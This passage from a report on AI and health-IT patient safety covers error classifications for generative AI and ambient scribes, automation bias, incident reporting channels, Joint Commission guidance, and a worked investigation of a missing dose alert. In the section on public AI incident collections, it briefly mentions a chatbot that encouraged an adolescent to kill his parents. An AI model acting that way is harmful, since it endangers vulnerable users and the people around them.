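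Contraindicated use is the closest of the three to automation bias, and it included the people who took a normal heart rhythm to mean that they were not having a heart attack. But if a radiologist follows a wrong result from a device approved for that task, the use isn't contraindicated, and the radiologist has operated the device correctly. The researchers assigned one main cause to each event, so they would probably classify this one as an algorithm error and not record that the radiologist had relied on the result.

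### A scheme for generative AI

In 2025, Hose, Handley and colleagues at the US hospital group MedStar published *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. Their scheme divides errors by whether they arise at the input or output stage of the AI system, with specific types at each stage. They tried it on chatbots that answer patients' questions and on an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's note.

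| Trial | Material | Errors | Omissions | Clinical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 27 medical questions | 45 | 42% | 50% low, 25% moderate, 25% high |
| Ambient scribe | 11 visits | 66 | 83% | 55% low, 45% moderate |

The scribe results appear to come from the simulation in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), which gives identical figures for one of the two products it tested. Researchers playing patients and medical residents playing physicians read aloud from scripts based on 11 real visits. Two residents read each script with each product, so the 66 errors in "11 visits" were spread over 22 notes, an average of three per note instead of six.

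Biro and colleagues sorted the errors into four types:

- omission, in which the draft leaves out key information
- addition of inappropriate or irrelevant information
- wrong output, such as linking the wrong test to a contrast agent
- text that is correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place

The second product made almost as many errors (61), but only 54% were omissions. Irrelevant or misplaced text made up 25% of its errors, compared with 6% for the first product. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own scribe makes the same kinds of errors as one evaluated in a published study. The products may also have changed since the test.

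The word "omission" can cause confusion because in the MedStar scheme it refers to something the AI leaves out of its answer or draft, while in research on automation bias it refers to an error by the user. The AI's omission can lead to the user's error, but a clinician who notices the gap and fills it has made no error. Treating the 83% as a measure of automation bias would therefore count the software's mistakes as the clinician's.

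Both trials are good evidence that trained reviewers can sort output errors when they can compare the draft with the script. They are weaker evidence about incident reports, which seldom include the script or the draft. The published results also do not test the input half of the scheme.

The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* classifies output errors differently, using seven categories for AI-written discharge documents and separating hallucinations from other factual errors. The treating physician lists the errors in each document, so any the physician overlooks will be missing from the list, even though overlooked errors are the most likely to reach the patient.

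### A wrong note that a physician signed

Suppose that a hospital receives this invented report:

> The patient took amoxicillin for a chest infection and developed hives and a swollen face. The note from last month's visit lists "no known drug allergies". The AI scribe drafted that note and the physician signed it.

The hospital still has the recording of the visit, in which the patient tells the physician about a bad reaction to penicillin. A second physician read the signed note and then prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

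| Part of the event | Magrabi's classification with the three added categories | Hose and colleagues | Sebin and Karaman Sebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft stated that there were no allergies | Algorithm error | Wrong output | AI behavior |
| The first physician signed it | Use error, at best | No code | Human-workflow mediation |
| The second physician prescribed amoxicillin | No code | No code | Decision or system effect |

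The failed review therefore has no code of its own in either classification. A coder could call it a use error, since signing the draft put wrong information in the record, but the same code would apply to a physician who typed "no known drug allergies" into the wrong chart. A coder who had to choose a single cause would probably choose the algorithm error. The MedStar scheme ends at the output stage, before the review takes place.

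Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace an event through five stages, from a weakness in the data or design to harm. Automation bias fits in the third stage, which covers what people do with the output, including whether they accept, question, ignore or verify it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin present the stages as a way of following events through a clinical system and acknowledge that nobody has validated this approach in practice. The third stage is also broad, since it groups an alert that nobody had time to read with a draft that someone trusted.

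Under the four questions for coders, the first physician's decision is possible automation bias. The draft was wrong, the physician had heard the patient mention the reaction, and the signature matches the output, but the report does not include the physician's reason for signing. A remark such as "I only skim them now, they're always right" would change the grade to "shown". The second physician's decision is not assessable, because the report does not indicate whether the patient or an older record could have revealed the allergy.

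A physician's signature on an AI-drafted note is poor evidence of a review, since the note looks the same whether the physician spent five minutes on it or none. The software's logs may help by showing how long the draft was open before it was signed. A physician who signed a 600-word draft four seconds after opening it could not have read it properly. But the logs would not show whether the physician trusted the AI scribe or was running late.

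Some research suggests that reviewers often miss errors in AI output. At the same event where Economou spoke, Raj Ratwani of MedStar described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using an AI draft that contained an error. According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said that 75% of the physicians missed it. He attributes this to people generally being bad at tasks that require sustained vigilance, so physicians could miss errors even if they don't trust the AI much.

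Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that tracked whether a language model's recommendations appeared in real patient records. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the final documentation. Unlike a set of incident reports, the study included harmful recommendations that did not reach the documentation. It doesn't establish that clinicians copied all 67, since some may have reached the same conclusion unaided. The model also removed an existing risk in 118 encounters, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

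Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that a clinician can notice an omission only by remembering what the patient said, which is difficult after several more visits, whereas a false statement is visible in the note. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. But the evidence came from clinicians auditing their own notes, and they could have overlooked the same omissions twice.

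### What Pennsylvania found

In October 2025, the Patient Safety Authority published results from a preliminary search of Pennsylvania's database for events involving AI, but gave no counts. The reports came from small and large hospitals and mainly concerned tools that interpret data from monitors, read images, take dictation or predict when a patient is about to get out of bed.

In most of the reports, staff were using AI to prevent or detect a problem. In many, a person missed an important finding on an image and AI detected it. In others, AI warned staff that a patient was about to leave the bed, but the patient fell before anyone arrived. These falls are not omission errors, because the software gave the alert and staff tried to respond.

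Only a few reports described AI as a cause. In some, the AI misread an image or data from a monitor. In another, a new AI program overwhelmed staff with notifications, which reportedly delayed them in identifying an urgent finding. That is closer to alert fatigue than to automation bias.

These results do not show that AI prevents more errors than it causes, because the errors it causes may be harder to recognize and report. When AI catches a missed fracture, the person writing the report knows that AI was involved because its finding revealed the mistake. When a radiologist accepts a wrong "no fracture" from the same program, nobody may notice until the patient returns in pain, and the report may then describe only a missed fracture. The Authority suggests that events may go unreported when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation and the mistake emerges much later.

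Experiments also give reason to doubt that such events are rare. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following the wrong advice. The clinicians judged written cases, so the effect in a hospital may be larger or smaller.

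### ECRI's new channel and survey

In August 2026, ECRI opened its problem reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). The network has accepted confidential reports on medical devices since 1972. Staff can now report suspected AI errors, wrong output or unsafe behavior, including problems caught before the output reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the person who sent it, which gives ECRI a chance to ask what the user saw and checked.

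ECRI announced the change together with a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Even if every definite answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 66%. About 11 people (9%) reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

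These percentages are shares of respondents, not of AI output. Someone who saw one bad note in a year counts the same as someone who saw 50, and people in safety roles are more likely than most to hear about errors. The large "unsure" group is perhaps the most useful result for analyzing incident reports. If more than a third of these respondents cannot tell whether they have encountered incorrect output, busy ward staff are unlikely to report it consistently.

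Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support in electronic records and clinical chatbots (31% each). Scribes have also raised concerns in England, where the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that they were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the 27 scribes in use there came under medical device regulation, so an analyst who searched only device reports could miss their errors.

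### Public collections of AI incidents

Several collections of AI incidents are public, but few of their entries resemble a hospital's incident reports. In *Uncovering AI's hidden risks*, Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) searched 15 sources for health-related incidents. They found 488 records from 2012 to 2025, but only 295 unique incidents after removing duplicates, so the raw count overstated the total by about two thirds.

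The largest theme was diagnostic and clinical errors (120 incidents), followed by bias and discrimination (92) and privacy and surveillance (77). The first theme covers wrong or misleading output, whether or not a clinician believed it. The collection also includes events outside health care, such as a chatbot that encouraged an adolescent to kill his parents.

Denecke and colleagues compare their 295 incidents with about 4.4 million reports in MAUDE and suggest that AI incidents are significantly underreported. They may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because most MAUDE reports concern devices without AI. Researchers who searched MAUDE specifically for AI devices found hundreds of reports, or at most somewhat over a thousand.

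The total also depends on what counts as an incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded 6,926 incidents in 2024. Of these, 360 concerned health care, according to *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*. That is more in one year than Denecke and colleagues found in 14 years. The monitor draws on news articles, and a process for submitting incidents directly is still in development, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

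News articles about AI and health do not always involve a patient. One entry, OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), summarizes a study in which the service failed to recommend emergency care in over half of serious cases. The study is useful evidence of a hazard, but no one in it was harmed by following the advice. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, lists hospitals as the victims of an insurance system in Kenya that reportedly rejected their legitimate claims as fraud.

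Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks case reports in academic journals are probably more accurate than these collections, and points out that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents. A single detailed case report is likely to be more useful for studying automation bias than hundreds of news summaries, because its author may have asked the patient or clinician why they followed the advice.

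### The minimum fields for an AI report

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports on AI incidents include the product and version, its intended use, the clinical setting, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, the action that followed, the severity, the affected subgroup, any corrective action, whether the problem recurred and, where possible, the number of times people used the tool. An investigator would want all of this, but a nurse at the end of a shift is unlikely to provide it, and long forms may mean fewer reports.

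Four fields would be enough for a coder to start assessing automation bias. For the invented allergy case, they might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Ambient scribe, version 4.2, installed three days earlier |
| Output shown | "No known drug allergies" (original draft attached) |
| What the user checked | The diagnosis and treatment plan, but not the allergy line |
| What the user did | Signed the draft without changes |

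Recording the AI's version would let an analyst see whether similar reports began after an update. The recorded output shows whether the AI was wrong. The third field records whether the user looked at any contrary evidence, and the fourth records whether the user's action matched the output. None of these fields directly records the user's reason, because a person who fears blame may not give it honestly, but a reviewer can ask about it afterwards.

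The hospital's software could fill in the first two fields automatically if the hospital keeps each draft and records which version produced it. This would also help when the reporter doesn't know that AI was involved. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding an AI flag to its safety reports and bringing in clinical reviewers who understand AI. A reviewer with a list of those algorithms could work out which ones contributed to a screen, even if the report mentions only "the computer".

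The other two fields depend on the person who used the tool. They need a "not known" option, since a colleague who discovers the allergic reaction a month later can't know which lines the physician read. The number of times people used the tool does not belong on the form, because the hospital can count signed drafts from its logs.

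## Acting on reports: the Joint Commission's guidance

A hospital that discovers a missing dose limit can correct its own software, but other hospitals with the same gap benefit only if someone tells them. In the United States, the Joint Commission helps spread such warnings. *Investigations of Health IT–related Deaths, Serious Injuries or Unsafe Conditions* (Castro, Buczkowski and colleagues, 2015) describes it as an independent nonprofit that accredits or certifies more than 20,000 health care organizations and programs. Hospitals have a strong reason to listen to it because they need accreditation to bill public and private insurers (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

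### How a sentinel event becomes an alert

When a hospital reports a sentinel event, a patient safety specialist at the Joint Commission reviews the hospital's root cause analysis. In the process Castro and colleagues describe, the hospital answers 24 questions about how the work should have gone, which steps went wrong, and what part human factors, the environment and the hospital's culture played. The specialist checks that the analysis is thorough and credible, then enters a summary in a database. If the Joint Commission first hears of a serious event from a complaint or the news, it makes sure the hospital has investigated.

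Under the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy (SE)* (2026), having a sentinel event does not affect accreditation, but willfully failing to respond to one can. Inspectors do not search for sentinel events during their visits, so the database still depends on hospitals reporting them. On January 1, 2027, the Joint Commission will replace its own list of events with the National Quality Forum's 28 serious reportable events, plus three that concern harm to staff, but reporting will remain voluntary. For nine of the 28, even a near miss will count.

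The Joint Commission publishes some of what it learns as Sentinel Event Alerts. Accredited organizations "should consider" the relevant suggestions in an alert, or "reasonable alternatives". A hospital may therefore reject a particular suggestion, but it must meet the related accreditation standards that each alert also lists.

### The alerts of 2008 and 2015

Alert 42, the Joint Commission's *Safely implementing health information and converging technologies* (2008), cites no sentinel events. Its main evidence is the MEDMARX data for 2006, in which computer technology was a cause of 43,372 of 176,409 medication errors (25%). Order entry was a cause of 10,752 errors, or 6.1% of the total. Schiff and colleagues later found the same share over more than seven years of MEDMARX reports.

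The alert also contains a statistical mistake. It attributes most of the harmful technology-related errors to mislabeled barcodes (5%), information management systems (2%) and unclear screens (1.5%), but these figures add up to only 8.5%. They are probably the share of each kind of error that harmed someone. If so, one of the 20 errors caused by mislabeled barcodes was harmful, as were about 41 of the 3,181 caused by dispensing devices. A hospital that took the statement literally might have worked on barcodes first, although dispensing devices probably caused more harmful errors.

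Joint Commission staff searched the sentinel event database for Alert 54, *Safe use of health information technology* (2015), and found 120 events related to health IT. But the three cases that open the alert come from ECRI, and each begins with a slip, such as clicking on the wrong room number.

Alert 42 lists 13 actions in no particular groups. Alert 54 has three headings, and most of the earlier actions fit under them:

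| Area | Alert 42 (2008) | Alert 54 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Monitor and report errors and near misses; consider telling outside bodies about significant problems | Report hazards before they harm anyone; check every harmful event for a health IT contribution; avoid blaming individuals |
| Process improvement | Grade alerts by urgency and decide which should block an order; have a pharmacist or department sign off on unusual orders | Look for possible failures in advance with checklists; test software before and after it goes live; track orders; monitor alert overrides |
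| Leadership | Involve clinicians in choosing systems; define who is responsible for them | Involve frontline users in planning; weigh the supplier's commitment to safety; control changes to the software |

The later alert is more useful for investigating an incident. It advises hospitals to collect information as soon as possible from the people involved, IT staff and the supplier, and warns that the software's role may not be obvious at first. Alert 42 is more specific about dangerous orders. If a hospital had followed its advice on unusual orders, the tenfold overdose in the earlier hypothetical case would have needed a pharmacist's approval, even with no dose limit in the software.

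### The 120 sentinel events

Castro and colleagues searched 3,375 sentinel events reported between January 2010 and June 2013, using coded fields and keywords such as "EHR" and the names of suppliers. The search produced 195 candidates. Two nurses and the lead investigator read the full reports, including the root cause analyses, and concluded that health IT had contributed to 120 events, or 3.6% of the total. Nobody read the other 3,180 for this purpose, so the search would have missed any event in which the hospital's own team overlooked the software.

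The 120 events affected 125 patients. Sixty-six died, 37 needed additional care or a longer stay, and 14 permanently lost some function. Only serious events enter the database, so these proportions don't measure how dangerous health IT is. Medication errors were the most common type (35 events), followed by surgery involving the wrong site, patient or procedure (23) and delays in treatment (14). Castro, Buczkowski and Hafner (2016) published the analysis in a journal as *The Contribution of Sociotechnical Factors to Health Information Technology–Related Sentinel Events*.

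The researchers identified 305 contributing factors and grouped them by the eight dimensions of Sittig and Singh's model:

| Dimension | Factors | Share of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interface | 101 | 33% |
| Workflow and communication | 72 | 24% |
| Clinical content | 70 | 23% |
| Internal policies and culture | 20 | 7% |
| People | 19 | 6% |
| Hardware and software | 18 | 6% |
| External rules and pressures | 3 | 1% |
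| Measurement and monitoring | 2 | 1% |

An average event had two or three factors, so interface problems could have contributed to far more than a third of the events.

The best evidence about reliance is in the clinical content group, which includes missing decision support. The hospitals' analyses often noted that clinicians were surprised by the lack of a safeguard, such as an alarm for an excessive dose. After some falls and suicides, hospitals reported that clinicians had expected the record to prompt them to assess the patient's risk. This is stronger evidence of omission errors than the 26 Pennsylvania reports that mentioned a missing alert, because it describes what clinicians expected.

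It still does not show automation bias. After a patient has died, a clinician may more easily remember expecting a prompt, and the summaries do not describe the other signs of risk the clinician had seen. Castro and colleagues also do not count these cases. In other events, the software had filled in a wrong dose, frequency or procedure and nobody corrected it. Those could be commission errors, or the clinicians may not have noticed what the software had entered.

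One factor in the researchers' classification is a discrepancy between what users expected of the technology and what it did. This factor is closer to a code for reliance than anything in the general schemes. It would apply to a nurse who assumed that the system checked morphine doses, but also to a physician who expected a button to work differently, so a coder would still need the four questions.

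As with the Pennsylvania reports, an analyst looking for missing alerts could easily search in the wrong place. Seventy factors concerned clinical content, but the researchers classified only 4 of the 147 devices involved as decision support systems.

Health Data Management's *Critics Take Joint Commission Sentinel Events Alert to Task* covers the reaction to Alert 54. Andrew Gettinger, then ONC's chief medical information officer, described the analysis as a search for signs of health IT in the database. Such a search is a reasonable use of 120 voluntarily reported events, but they could not support a national ranking of the causes of harm.

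### The alerts' advice on relying on software

Neither alert uses the term "automation bias". Alert 42 states that technology-related events may involve errors "of either commission or omission", but it uses these words for errors in general. Its warning about "over-reliance on vendor advice" refers to managers who buy a system without an independent opinion. Alert fatigue is the only clinician response to a system's output that it discusses directly.

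Alert 54 recommends that hospitals train users in the "capabilities and limitations" of a system and that clinicians be able to override the computer's suggestions when necessary. Both measures could reduce misplaced trust. Training would have helped the nurse in the longer version of the morphine report, who assumed that the system would flag a high dose. However, training can cover only the limitations that the hospital knows about. At the site where managers had forgotten to turn the alerts back on, an instructor would probably have taught staff to expect warnings.

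The ability to override a system's output helps only clinicians who already doubt it. The Joint Commission's advice to monitor overrides has a similar limit. A high number of overrides may be a sign of alert fatigue, but monitoring them can't detect cases where the system failed to show an alert.

### The guidance on AI

In September 2025, the Joint Commission issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

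The guidance advises hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool, to agree in the contract on who will monitor it, and to keep checking it after installation. Hospitals should also arrange for suppliers to tell them about updates that might require an extra check. How often to check depends on how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong. Tools that inform clinical decisions need frequent checks, while those that "simply help" with documentation need only periodic ones.

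This distinction could mislead a hospital about ambient scribes. A scribe is a documentation tool, but in the invented amoxicillin case a physician prescribed a dangerous drug after reading a note that a scribe had drafted. The hospital would do better to classify a scribe by how clinicians use its notes.

For safety events, the guidance recommends confidential, "blinded" reporting to an independent organization that can share lessons without identifying the hospital. Hospitals can use channels they already have, such as patient safety organizations, the sentinel event process and, for regulated devices, the FDA. ECRI's network, which Taylor describes, is now another option. Blinding may encourage people to report a decision they regret. But if it also prevents the analyst from contacting the reporter, nobody can ask what the clinician saw or checked, so the hospital should find this out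 before it removes the names.

As examples of what to report, the guidance lists unsafe recommendations, a sharp decline in performance after an update, and biased outputs, which are all failures of the tool. It mentions overreliance as a risk, but links it to a diminished role for human judgment, "depersonalized care" and ethical dilemmas. Hospitals that want reports of clinicians accepting wrong output will have to ask for them explicitly.

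The guidance was still not part of the accreditation requirements when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. They doubted that many hospitals could afford to follow it, because nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Courts may nevertheless use it when deciding what counts as reasonable care, which could shift some liability from physicians to hospitals.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). It is voluntary and open even to organizations the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification covers how an organization manages AI, not whether a particular tool works. CHAI published detailed playbooks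 for hospitals a few days before the launch.

Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas of certification standards and eight elements of the playbooks. Neither list has a separate heading for incident reporting, as the 2025 guidance did, though the standards on monitoring safety may include it. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health network to earn the certification, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

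### Does the guidance change practice?

There is little direct evidence that it does. To measure the effect of an alert, researchers would need to compare hospitals that adopted its suggestions with similar hospitals that did not, before and after the alert. They could compare the hospitals better by entering dangerous test orders than by counting incident reports.

Alert 42 recommended blocking the most dangerous orders, yet most of the wrong orders in Schiff and colleagues' tests went through. In 2018, three years after Alert 54, the national sample of hospitals still failed to prevent a third of known serious medication errors. The problem persisted after the alerts, but protection might have been worse without them.

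In October 2020, the Pew Charitable Trusts, MedStar and the University of Utah urged the Joint Commission to include the safe use of electronic records in its hospital accreditation program (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020). They evidently thought voluntary advice and the existing standards were not enough. An accreditation requirement would give hospitals a stronger incentive, although inspectors can confirm that a hospital has a testing policy more easily than they can confirm that its alerts work.

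Palmieri and colleagues cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey came out before the guidance, so it can serve as a baseline. Certified hospitals may do better in a later survey, but many were probably more careful to begin with.

### Investigating one missing alert

Suppose a physician orders 2,000 milligrams of a drug for a child who needs 200. The nurse notices the error and does not give the drug. She writes in her report, "Tenfold overdose ordered, no alert. Not given." Neither Joint Commission alert sets out a complete procedure for investigating such a report, but a hospital could combine their advice with the methods that the VA's investigators and Schiff and colleagues used.

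The hospital should first protect other patients, for example by having pharmacists check every order for this drug by hand. It should then record the state of the software before anyone repairs it. If a technician added the missing dose limit first, a later test would produce a warning that the physician never saw. IT staff should save the software version, the dose limits, the child's recorded weight, the order history and the alert log. For an AI tool, they should also save the original output.

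IT staff may not expect this task. At one of the four medical centers Castro and colleagues visited, the IT team said its role in patient safety was mainly to install technology, not to investigate events.

Someone should interview the physician soon, before the test results are known. Open questions such as "What did you look at before signing?" and "What did you expect the system to do?" are better than "Did you rely on the alert?", which suggests an answer. The interviewer should also ask what the physician knew about the usual dose and the child's weight.

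An investigator then enters the same order for a test patient with the saved settings, using an account with the physician's permissions, because alerts can differ between users. The test and the interview answer different questions:

| Test result | Physician's account | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | "It looked high, but I thought the system would stop it" | Automation bias shown |
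| No warning | "I didn't see the extra zero, and I wasn't thinking about alerts" | A slip that the software failed to catch; automation bias absent |
| Clear warning | "I click through those" | Alert fatigue |
| Clear warning | "Nothing came up" | Unresolved until someone checks the alert log |

If no warning appears, the hospital and the supplier need to find out whether the limit never existed or disappeared in an update. They should also search for other patients affected by the missing limit. Suppose the logs show 800 orders for the drug since the last update, four of them above the safe maximum. Pharmacists or nurses stopped three, including this one, but another child received the fourth overdose and nobody reported it. The hospital must now find out what happened to that child. If the harm was severe, the case is a sentinel event, and the hospital has 45 business days to complete its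 analysis.

The search also counts the orders that should have triggered the alert. But it does not show why the other three physicians signed, so someone would have to interview them too.

The fix should be stronger than a reminder to be careful. The hospital could block orders above the maximum dose, then test the limit with both dangerous and correct doses, because physicians would soon learn to work around a limit that blocked correct orders. It should also check whether other drugs lack limits, and review overrides a few weeks later.

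Finally, the hospital should tell the nurse what it found and what it changed. It should send the supplier the software version, the settings and the exact steps that reproduce the fault, and ask whether other customers have the same blank limit. A confidential report to a patient safety organization would let other hospitals check their own systems without waiting for the supplier's answer.
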